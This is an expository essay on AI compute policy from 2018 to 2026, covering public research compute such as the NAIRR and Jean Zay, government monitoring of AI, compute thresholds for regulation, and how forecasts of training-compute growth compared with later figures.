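Buchanan wanted the United States to limit China's supply of compute and to make compute affordable for its own academic researchers. Others cared mainly about the researchers. A handful of companies were training nearly all the largest language models, and if progress kept coming from scale, everyone else would fall further behind. A university that cannot train a leading model has trouble studying how such models behave or testing different designs at the same size. A government that depends on universities for independent advice then has to ask the companies about their own products. People with these concerns proposed that governments supply researchers with compute and continuously record what AI systems could do.

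The argument for supplying compute to researchers depends only on the belief that leading research is expensive, so scaling matters here mainly because it affects how much that research costs. If the largest models need several times more compute each year, a public machine that matches industry's when a government orders it will be too small by the time it opens.

### Unequal access to compute

The most cited evidence that a lack of compute was shutting people out of AI research came from *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), by Nur Ahmed of Western University in Canada and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech. They looked at who had written 171,394 papers at 57 leading computer science conferences. Ahmed and Wahed took 2012 as the turning point because that year a neural network trained on graphics processors, chips designed for video games, unexpectedly won the ImageNet image recognition contest,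 and researchers rushed to adopt the method.

They estimated what AI conferences would have looked like without the rush by using conferences in other parts of computer science, such as software engineering, which the new method had barely affected. By this estimate, the technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 were publishing 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have. Universities ranked in the world's top 50 were publishing 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 were publishing 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 were publishing five fewer. These are large effects, since the companies averaged only 23 papers a year per conference across computer science.

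The evidence that compute was the cause is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in the papers and found that large technology companies wrote more about deep learning, which uses a lot of compute, than universities did. They did not measure how many chips anyone had. A shortage of compute at universities would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of people or data. They note that companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018 and owned large datasets nobody else could use. They write in the abstract that access to compute drove the divergence, but their claim in the introduction that it did so "in part" is easier to defend.

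Leading universities had gained almost as much as the companies. On this evidence, what Ahmed and Wahed called the "compute divide" separated rich institutions from poorer ones more than industry from academia. GPT-3 drew attention to another gap, because even the richest universities were not training models of that size. The two gaps call for different remedies. A government could give hundreds of middling universities a modest amount of time on ordinary AI chips for the price of one very large machine. But it would have to buy the very large machine to let academics study models like GPT-3 at full size. People who argued for public compute tended to cite both gaps, and did not always make clear which problem they wanted to solve.

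Ahmed and Wahed worried mainly about fairness. They thought a small, unrepresentative group would decide what AI was for, and they reported that historically Black and Hispanic-serving universities were underrepresented at the main AI conferences. They cited Hestness and colleagues and OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute, among others, for the claim that more compute gives better results. They compared the estimated $35 million cost of training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world. They concluded that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud".

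Other readers interpreted the findings similarly. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarised a news story about the work and connected it with calls for a national public cloud, which would bring in people "no matter their access to resources". The NSCAI's staff also cited the work, but for a purpose more related to China.

### The National AI Research Resource

The idea of a research cloud came from Stanford. In March 2020, two months before OpenAI published GPT-3, the directors of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, called on the government to build one. In the National AI Initiative Act, Congress told the National Science Foundation and the White House science office to set up a task force to plan the facility, not build it. The task force would have 18 months from the appointment of its members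 to produce a roadmap for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had recommended the task force, and two months after the Act it asked Congress to fund whatever the task force proposed. The summary of *Accelerating AI Innovation*, chapter 11 of the commission's final report, presents the issue as one of national strength. It warns that American AI was becoming concentrated in fewer organisations and places, and pursuing fewer lines of research, while China's government was directing its own AI effort. The commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double each year to reach $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted researchers outside the leading companies and universities to have compute, data and testing facilities.

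The chapter's longer blueprint, also called *Accelerating AI Innovation*, proposed that the NAIRR offer verified researchers and students compute, datasets, educational tools and technical support. The NAIRR would rely on partnerships with private companies to avoid the high initial cost of a government data centre. Critics replied that renting from the largest cloud companies would strengthen the firms whose dominance the NAIRR was supposed to reduce. The commissioners asked for $30 million a year at first, which companies would add to and which would grow as more people used the NAIRR. This initial request was about a thousandth of the research budget the commissioners proposed for 2026. It would have helped many students and small laboratories, but it would not have paid for much work on models the size of GPT-3.

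The commissioners cited Ahmed and Wahed on the compute divide, but in this part of the chapter they did not cite Kaplan and colleagues or any other work on scaling laws. They accepted that the cutting edge of many AI methods needed a great deal of data and computing power, but they regarded the industry's concentration on one method as a weakness. They wanted public money to support alternatives, including systems that learn from less data and hybrids of neural networks with older techniques based on explicit rules. They listed common sense, causal reasoning and self-assessment among the research needed for "more general AI", without suggesting that larger models might acquire these abilities. Someone who fully believed the scaling hypothesis would have spent the money differently, but the commissioners wanted academics to have compute partly so that they could look for something other than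 scale.

Stanford HAI followed in October 2021 with a white paper by Daniel Ho, Jennifer King and colleagues, *Building a National AI Research Resource*. Much of it concerned data, particularly how researchers could use government records without violating anyone's privacy. On compute, the Stanford group mainly questioned the plan to rent, estimating that commercial cloud services would cost several times as much as a dedicated public supercomputer if researchers kept the machine busy. The case for building the resource was again that companies had the compute and were drawing researchers away from universities, leaving less room for research with public value but no immediate market. Li, one of the people who had first asked for the cloud, also helped design it as a member of the government's task force.

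The task force published its interim report, *Envisioning a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, in May 2022. It proposed a mixture of public and commercial machines under a single operator, open to researchers at universities and non-profits and to some small companies with federal research grants. The stated aims were to encourage innovation, bring a wider range of people into AI, increase the country's research capacity and make AI more trustworthy. The task force cited scale as the reason researchers without large budgets were being left out.

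In January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, the task force delivered its final report and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. That averages $433 million a year, about 14 times the starting point the NSCAI had suggested less than two years earlier. The comparison is rough because the NSCAI expected its figure to grow, and the task force was pricing a complete system. But the task force was also planning for larger models, and wanted the NAIRR to include at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters.

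That target is a clear sign of the influence of scaling research on the NAIRR documents, but Chinchilla had already made it ambiguous. If a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the number OpenAI used for GPT-3, training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand A100s running at 40% of their top speed could do this in about five and a half months. If the developer instead follows the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues and uses 21 trillion tokens, training takes 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same chips would need about 32 years. A machine capable of the first training run would be a good academic facility, but one that could finish the second within a year would need more than 30,000 A100s.

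Congress did not provide the money. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government, most of which lent computing time, software or data. Nvidia alone promised $30 million worth. A bill to make the resource permanent, the CREATE AI Act, expired at the end of 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The Trump administration kept the programme, and in 2025 the Foundation began looking for an organisation to run it over the longer term. At the start of 2026 the NAIRR was still a pilot that depended heavily on donated compute, while companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. It shared moderate amounts of compute among many researchers, an approach suited to the divide that Ahmed and Wahed described, but it had not given universities the means to build or check a leading model.

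### What governments would measure

A government with no supercomputer could still track what AI companies were doing, and Whittlestone and Clark (2021) explained how in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone researched AI policy at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark had recently left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. They thought AI kept surprising governments because officials had no regular source of information about it. When something happened, such as the rapid spread of facial recognition or faked videos, officials called in experts, which was slow and depended on someone noticing the problem. To manage inflation and road traffic, by contrast, governments collected statistics.

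Whittlestone and Clark defined measuring as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a particular question, such as how accurate a system is or whether it treats people fairly. Monitoring meant repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They proposed that governments do both for systems already in use and for new abilities emerging from research.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example for systems in use is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its product in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets technical standards, then tested more than a hundred systems, found significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and published 1,200 pages of supporting analysis. These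 were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, so that regulators could spot a system that fell below the standard and companies would have a reason to fix problems before anyone published them.

To track research, officials would count papers by topic and country, follow scores on standard tests, and run competitions where no good test existed. They would record how much different industries spent on AI. They would also estimate who controlled AI talent, data, compute and the means of producing compute, to see which organisations a regulator might need to deal with. If they found that AI tools for attacking computer networks were improving faster than tools for defending them, they could fund research into network defence. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilots. Governments could hire outside researchers for some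 of the work, but should choose the goals and keep the core data themselves to build their own expertise.

Scaling laws appear once in this argument, as one reason to think that monitoring would give advance warning. Whittlestone and Clark cited Kaplan and colleagues, among others, as a promising sign that some progress was predictable, and wrote that scaling laws gave "a high-level indication" of what future systems could do. They compared this with Moore's Law, which had let governments plan around the falling price of computation. The comparison is generous, since Moore's Law led fairly directly to a price that planners could use, while scaling laws predict only loss. Within six months, Ganguli, Clark and colleagues had written a paper stressing how little loss reveals about specific abilities.

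The proposal still holds after this correction, because governments can use measurements to plan if progress is predictable and need to measure more often if it isn't. A more serious limitation is that Whittlestone and Clark said officials should examine what was commercially available and should not ask companies for more access than an ordinary customer gets. This made the plan more acceptable to industry, but it also meant that a government would learn what a new model could do at the same time as the public. Scaling laws gave companies a forecast of their next model before they trained it, while governments would have had to work from the published literature.

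Whittlestone and Clark, himself a co-founder of a private AI laboratory, also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would know more and more that officials did not. Politicians would write hurried laws after unpleasant surprises, and private interests would pay for measurement schemes that served commercial needs.

### The Senate hearing of 29 September 2022

Clark took both proposals to the US Senate eight days before BIS issued the October 2022 controls. He spoke as a co-founder of Anthropic and was one of six witnesses at a Commerce Committee hearing on emerging computing technologies. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022) is the fullest account of scale that the senators received. It describes a new kind of AI system that could do many tasks and that differed from others in using very large datasets, tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, and hundreds to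 thousands of specialised chips running for months. Clark wrote that training one cost "millions to tens of millions of dollars" and that, as a result, a small group of mostly private organisations was building them.

He supported this with OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure, which was four years old and so understated the growth. Academics had run most of the largest experiments until about 2010, he wrote, and companies now ran the vast majority. He did not use the term "scaling law", and he cited the Chinchilla research only to show that language models train on billions of documents. He told the senators that AI had become expensive, but not why companies were so confident that spending more would work. He never mentioned that researchers could predict a model's loss from its compute, or that these predictions had held up over many orders of magnitude.

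Clark asked Congress to fund the research it had authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, together with better measurement of AI in the United States and abroad. He also wanted it to be ambitious about the NAIRR and to pay NIST to develop tests for AI systems and places to run them. He conceded that industry would probably continue to lead, and asked only that academics be able to work close enough to the frontier to check the companies' systems. He asked who would decide which very large experiments could run on a public machine, and thought it better to work this out in public than inside companies.

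His argument for testing had changed since 2021, and he now emphasised that AI systems could have unexpected abilities. He wrote that after OpenAI released GPT-3, people outside the company discovered that it could do some basic computer programming. At the hearing he compared the new systems to a Swiss Army knife whose owner does not know all its tools until after building it and testing it for a long time.

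Clark's case was partly about China. Huawei had published the first public replication of GPT-3 in April 2021, 11 months after OpenAI's paper. A group linked to Tsinghua University had since released GLM-130B, which he called the best openly available language model. He thought China and the United States were at roughly the same point in AI.

Anthropic stood to gain from some of what Clark recommended. Public tests would save it work, since it was already writing many of its own, and a national effort built around large models would confirm the importance of the models it built. The NAIRR, however, would have worked against Anthropic's interests in recruiting. Clark told the senators that Anthropic attracted people from leading research universities partly because "we have more computers than them", and that he did not think this should be the case. An official still had reason to want a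 second opinion on how important large models would become, and none of the other five witnesses worked at a company that built them.

The transcript, published as the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024), shows that the committee took up little of this. The hearing also covered quantum computing and blockchains. Maria Cantwell, the chair, opened with the shortage of trained workers, and most of her colleagues focused on that or on their own states' share of research money. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican, asked Clark to explain the NAIRR to people who had studied the liberal arts. Amy Klobuchar asked how it would help the country lead. Others asked Clark about fairness, self-driving cars and cybersecurity. No senator asked whether larger models would keep getting better, how much the next ones would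 cost, or what they might be able to do. Export controls came up in an answer about quantum computers that might break encryption.

Clark had tried to show the committee what a language model could do. He ended his opening statement by saying that an AI had written the last few sentences. When Cantwell asked him to explain, he said he had given Anthropic's language model the first part of his testimony and asked it for a conclusion. The senators laughed, and the next witness began. ChatGPT was released two months later, and anyone with an internet connection could then see a language model write text like this.

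Among the other witnesses, Trey Breckenridge, who ran the supercomputing centre at Mississippi State University, said the most about computing power. He warned that the United States' share of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had fallen from over half in 2012 to 23%, while China's had risen from under 14% to over 45%. (Cantwell later gave figures that put China's share at about 35%.) Governments have compared supercomputers for decades, so this argument about scale was much older than scaling laws. The ranking is based on performance on a standard mathematical problem, which is little guide to who can train a large language model. Breckenridge pointed out that counting machines could also mislead, since the fastest American one had more capacity than the other 127 American machines on the list combined.

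After the hearing, Cantwell sent written questions that drew on Clark's testimony. She wrote that building large AI models could cost tens of millions of dollars, citing only the top of Clark's range, and take 300,000 times more compute than experiments of the previous decade. She asked Breckenridge and Nancy Albritton, the dean of engineering at the University of Washington, what the government could do besides the NAIRR. Breckenridge recommended partnerships between government, industry and universities. Albritton mentioned DeepMind's work on protein structure and the need for research on AI ethics, then discussed quantum computing. Neither discussed large models. The printed record contains no written answers from Clark.

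### Britain, France and the OECD

Other governments were also deciding how much compute their researchers needed, usually with less talk of a race. In its National AI Strategy, the British government promised a review, which became the Future of Compute review, led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and research executive at Google. His panel treated AI as one of several uses of compute, alongside older ones such as climate modelling. In March 2023 it recommended a new national supercomputer and a separate resource for AI researchers with at least 3,000 of the best AI accelerators. The government promised about £900 million that month. Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 accelerators, opened fully in 2025.

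Some of the people who responded to the review's 2022 call for evidence wanted it to go further. Whittlestone, who had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and researchers from other institutes urged the government to consider compute as a means of oversight. An organisation that provides a very large computer can see who is running very large experiments on it, and can require safety checks as a condition of access. Clark made the same point to the Senate about the NAIRR. The review concentrated on supply, and Whittlestone's centre called the result a missed opportunity.

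France already had a suitable machine, the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, had recommended a public supercomputer for AI in a 2018 report to the government, and Jean Zay went into service the following year. France made its decision before Kaplan and colleagues published their work on scaling laws, because its AI researchers needed computing power.

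In 2022 Jean Zay proved large enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. BigScience, a collaboration of over a thousand volunteers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, used 384 of its A100s for just under four months to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on about 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. By the usual formula, the training took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's. The public grant of computing time was worth roughly €3 million. BigScience published the model and much of the information about its training, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-3.

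This is the best evidence from the period that public compute could do what its supporters hoped, but it also shows the limits. BLOOM came out two years after GPT-3 and used about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended in a paper published weeks after BLOOM's training began. By then Google had trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used more than six times as much compute as BLOOM. The national facility was behind the frontier, but it could reproduce the previous generation of models for other people to study, which is very useful to anyone who wants to check how such models work.

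In 2021 and 2022, an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, worked on a more basic problem, which was that governments did not know how much AI compute they had. Its report, *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), observed that many countries had written AI strategies without checking whether they had enough compute to carry them out. It advised governments to consider how much capacity they had, how well people could use it, and how secure and sustainable it was. An Nvidia executive helped lead the group, which was natural for a technical subject but meant that a seller of AI chips was advising governments on how to assess their need for such chips.

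### From measuring capability to counting operations

None of these programmes used compute to decide which AI systems the law should cover. The European Union faced a related question in 2022, when member governments were negotiating their version of the AI Act. The European Commission had drafted the law around particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had not provided for models that could be used for almost anything. The Council of the EU, where the governments meet, added rules for "general purpose AI" in the text it adopted on 6 December 2022. It defined these systems by their function, as ones intended to perform generally applicable tasks such as recognising images, answering questions or translating. The definition did not mention compute, parameters or any other measure of size, so a small translation program might have fallen under it along with GPT-3.

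Within a year, compute had become the preferred measure for deciding which AI models to regulate. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report how they were protecting the model and the results of their safety tests. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological data, and also covered very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate and test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

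The EU threshold is about 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3, and the American threshold is about 320 times that compute. A trillion-parameter model with the same ratio of training data to parameters as Chinchilla would have exceeded both thresholds. The NAIRR task force might have hoped universities would train such a model.

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments look at what any customer could buy. A compute threshold addresses the weakness in that plan. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, so a government can ask about the model before the public, or even the developer, knows what it can do. Proposals for mandatory reporting have since broadened. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls on governments to require AI developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and to protect employees who report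 problems. It argues that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed.

The thresholds rely on scaling more directly than the NAIRR did, because they assume that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. The measured laws support only part of this assumption. Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula gives a model at the American threshold a loss about 25% lower than GPT-3's, though this extends the formula well beyond the range in which they trusted it. The loss doesn't show what the model could do, and better methods such as Chinchilla's can get more from the same compute. The EU's legislators allowed for this by letting the Commission change the threshold as methods improve and apply the stricter rules to models that fall below it.

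## The view that growth in compute would soon slow

The officials who set compute thresholds in 2023 and 2024 expected training runs to keep getting larger. Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers had argued that this growth could not continue for long at the pace of the previous decade. They accepted that compute had driven much of the progress in AI, but argued that each improvement cost many times more than the one before, so developers would run out of money, chips or ways to make the chips work together. If they were right, governments had less reason to organise AI policy around compute and more reason to look for people who could make progress with less of it.

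### Doubling every 3.4 months

The pace they doubted comes from the 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that Buchanan and Clark cited, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 prominent systems. When a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations, much as Brown and colleagues later did for GPT-3. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. They used both methods for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three, but that error is small compared with the 300,000-fold increase they found.

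That increase amounts to about 18 doublings in just over five years, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Compute therefore doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than tenfold each year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's Law. Better chips explain part of the change, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. AlexNet's developers used two graphics processors, and the largest projects between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100.

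Growth of this kind is hard to sustain because the cost rises almost as fast as the compute. Amodei and Hernandez acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it, but they thought the trend could last several more years because the largest training runs still used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Within two months, however, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the largest experiments would quickly become unaffordable.

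### The price of a lower error rate

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined how much compute each improvement took. The group, led from MIT, collected 1,058 papers on five tasks: classifying images, detecting objects in them, answering questions, finding names in text, and translating. Few papers reported their compute in full, so for most tasks the group estimated it from the number of processors, their speed and the training time.

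They had theoretical reasons to expect that reducing error would take a lot of compute. In the networks they considered, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of data, so the compute needed for training grows with the square of the data. Error falls, at best, in inverse proportion to the square root of the data. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute.

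Real networks did much worse than this. For image classification, the compute a network used on each image rose with about the ninth power of its performance, so halving the error took roughly 500 times as much compute. When Thompson and colleagues measured the hardware used for training instead, the power was about 14. The best system they considered misclassified 11.5% of ImageNet pictures and cost about $1 million to train. By their projection, reaching 5% error would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion.

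They did not expect anyone to spend that much, and concluded that progress would depend on far more efficient methods. But the projection depended heavily on the choice of curve. A different curve, in which compute rises exponentially as performance improves, fitted the data almost as well and gave a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars for the same target. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, so neither is much use as a forecast of cost, though both suggest that the target would be very expensive.

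Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar in language models, where halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Error rates and loss are different measures, but both groups thought large reductions would take a lot of compute. They drew different lessons partly because they had different interests. Thompson and colleagues wanted to know how much it would cost to reach a fixed target on an existing test. A company training a language model does not have to halve its loss, because a much smaller reduction may bring new abilities that customers will pay for. The image results could not show whether that would happen.

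### Lohn and Musser's projection

In January 2022 CSET, which had earlier argued for controlling chip exports, published *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief that presented the cost argument to policymakers. It extended the 3.4-month trend into the future and calculated when the trend would become impossible to sustain. Jared Kaplan and Neil Thompson both commented on the work.

They began with cost. At Google's cloud prices, one petaflop/s-day on its TPU v3 accelerators cost about $450, assuming the chips always ran at top speed. That gave a price of $1.65 million for GPT-3. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more realistic, but used the low figure so as not to exaggerate how soon the money would run out. On the trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would need over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. They then compared later models on the trend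 with famous public projects:

| Date on the trend | Cost of training one model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

Cheaper computing would hardly prolong the trend. Cloud prices had barely moved since 2017, and Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more standard-precision computing per dollar than the chip before it. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of a model would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. Halving the price of compute allows only one more doubling for the same money, and on this trend a doubling took just 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or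 three years at the latest.

The supply of chips implied a similar date. From Nvidia's sales, they estimated that data centres received about 35 million accelerators a year, a figure they suspected was too high. Even with that many, a model on the trend would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years by December 2025. If the estimate were off by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year.

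Later figures suggest they were right to be suspicious. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would have needed about six years to train the model Lohn and Musser described.

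They thought the remaining limit, the difficulty of running very large models, was arguably the main obstacle, but they gave no date for it. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, took up 280 graphics processors. Its developers divided the layers of the network among 35 servers and split each layer across eight processors. The more processors a model is spread over, the more time they can spend waiting for one another's results. Some experts doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more processors than they already used.

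Lohn and Musser also saw signs that growth had already slowed. When OpenAI released GPT-3, a model on the trend line would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, but GPT-3 had used only 3,640. Nvidia's researchers later estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000. If someone had released that model in October 2021, it would have been about a year behind the trend.

Lohn and Musser's brief is one of the few policy documents of the period to use the scaling laws for a calculation. Using equations from Kaplan's group, they estimated that a GPT-4 a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days to train and cost about $200 million. A model of 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they thought a country could easily afford. About two months later, the Chinchilla results made these estimates obsolete. Training their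 hypothetical GPT-4 on 20 tokens per parameter, as those results suggested, would have taken nearly 1,000 times as much compute as they had estimated.

### Algorithms and talent instead of hardware

Lohn and Musser expected AI progress to continue, with researchers relying more on better algorithms, more efficient hardware and systems designed for particular problems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had transformed part of biology after training that took a few weeks on 16 TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

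They were cautious about what gains in algorithmic efficiency could achieve. By 2018 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the compute used in 2012, but over the same period the compute used in the largest projects had grown 300,000-fold. Algorithms had already been improving throughout the boom, so they would have to improve faster to make up for slower growth in compute.

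They advised the US government to compete for people more than for hardware, by spending more on AI and computer science education, issuing more H-1B visas (for skilled foreign workers) to AI researchers, and making the country more attractive to immigrants generally. They supported giving academics compute through the NAIRR, but doubted that it could match what major research centres already used. They wanted it to train researchers in efficient methods and in running models across many chips. They also wanted vetted outside researchers to have access to the largest models, since few people would be able to build their own.

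Most of this advice was sensible whether or not compute growth slowed. Skilled researchers are useful even when compute is plentiful, and the companies with the most chips were also hiring as many researchers as they could. The forecast mattered more for Lohn and Musser's warning to governments against "simply outspending rivals on computing power", which is good advice only if extra spending will soon stop producing much extra compute. They did not discuss export controls, but a country cut off from new chips would fall behind more slowly if the leading companies could not keep adding compute quickly.

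### A slower trend from more data

A month later, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which used a much larger dataset, covering 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute had doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also argued that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, when companies with big budgets began using 10 to 100 times as much compute as everyone else. Within this group, compute doubled about every ten months. OpenAI's 15 systems included ordinary models from the early years and very large ones from the later years, so a single line through them was steeper than the growth in either group.

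Sevilla and colleagues also describe a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown several hundredfold in the roughly two and a half years between them. So the trend had broken well before Lohn and Musser predicted its end. They noticed that GPT-3 was below the trend line, yet wrote elsewhere in their brief that the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted until GPT-3. Their own figure for the growth from AlexNet to GPT-3, 600,000-fold in under eight years, implies a doubling time of nearly five months.

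The newer estimates were uncertain too, especially for the largest models. The sample included only 16 of these, and their doubling time could plausibly have been anywhere from about eight to 17 months. Sevilla and colleagues had chosen which models to include partly by intuition, and said they were not confident that the two groups were distinct.

### What happened by 2025

By now it is possible to check these rates. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and each doubling time gives a different figure for five years later:

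| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Projected training compute in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 6 months | Sevilla and colleagues, since 2010 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10 months | Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The largest known training run of 2025 was for xAI's model Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is uncertain because it depends largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. Still, it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 to fit the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months, and it is very close to what doubling every six months would have produced.

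That success was partly luck. Sevilla and colleagues classed GPT-3 as a very large model, so a reader who followed their categories would have used the ten-month doubling time and predicted about a twenty-fifth of the actual compute. Growth in compute for the largest models sped up after 2022 instead of settling at the slower rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

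If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months after GPT-3, it would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, in September 2022. If it had doubled every six months, it would have reached the threshold in mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order.

Only informal estimates exist for the largest models of 2026. They put training compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the chips available to the companies. The size of data centres also gives a rough ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI's largest site had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. If xAI used the whole site to train one model for three months, at 40% of top speed, the training run would use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the old trend, the largest training run would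 have used 400 times as much.

Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the old rate could not last. Their conclusion was robust because even large errors in the price or supply of chips would have moved their dates by only months. They could not use the same method to predict the rate that would follow. Fivefold annual growth is much slower than elevenfold, but it still multiplied the compute in the largest models by more than 1,000 in five years. An official who took the brief to mean that hardware would soon matter less would have been badly wrong about the next four years.

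Lohn and Musser mainly underestimated how much private companies would spend. They doubted that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as the search for the Higgs boson had cost, and as far as anyone knows, no one has. But OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Colossus 2 alone had cost about $36 billion by August. These sums pay for many training runs and for serving customers, whose payments recover some of the money. Lohn and Musser compared AI models with scientific projects, which governments fund without expecting revenue.

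Chips also improved more than they had assumed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Engineers also used many more chips together. Running at 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would take about five months to do the computation needed to train Grok 4.

The case for better algorithms has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, even as its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that research consisted of experiments to find better training methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. But the companies needed enormous amounts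 of compute to find those improvements, so algorithms have not been the cheap alternative to hardware that Lohn and Musser hoped for.

### Limits in 2026

Chip supply is again growing more slowly than the compute that leading developers use. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. AI chips also need fast memory and specialised packaging, so a shortage of either can delay production. Renting a graphics processor cost about 30% more in 2026 as demand rose. Lohn and Musser had warned that prices might rise in this way, though they were writing during the general chip shortage of 2021.

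So far, the leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow little faster than the world's total.

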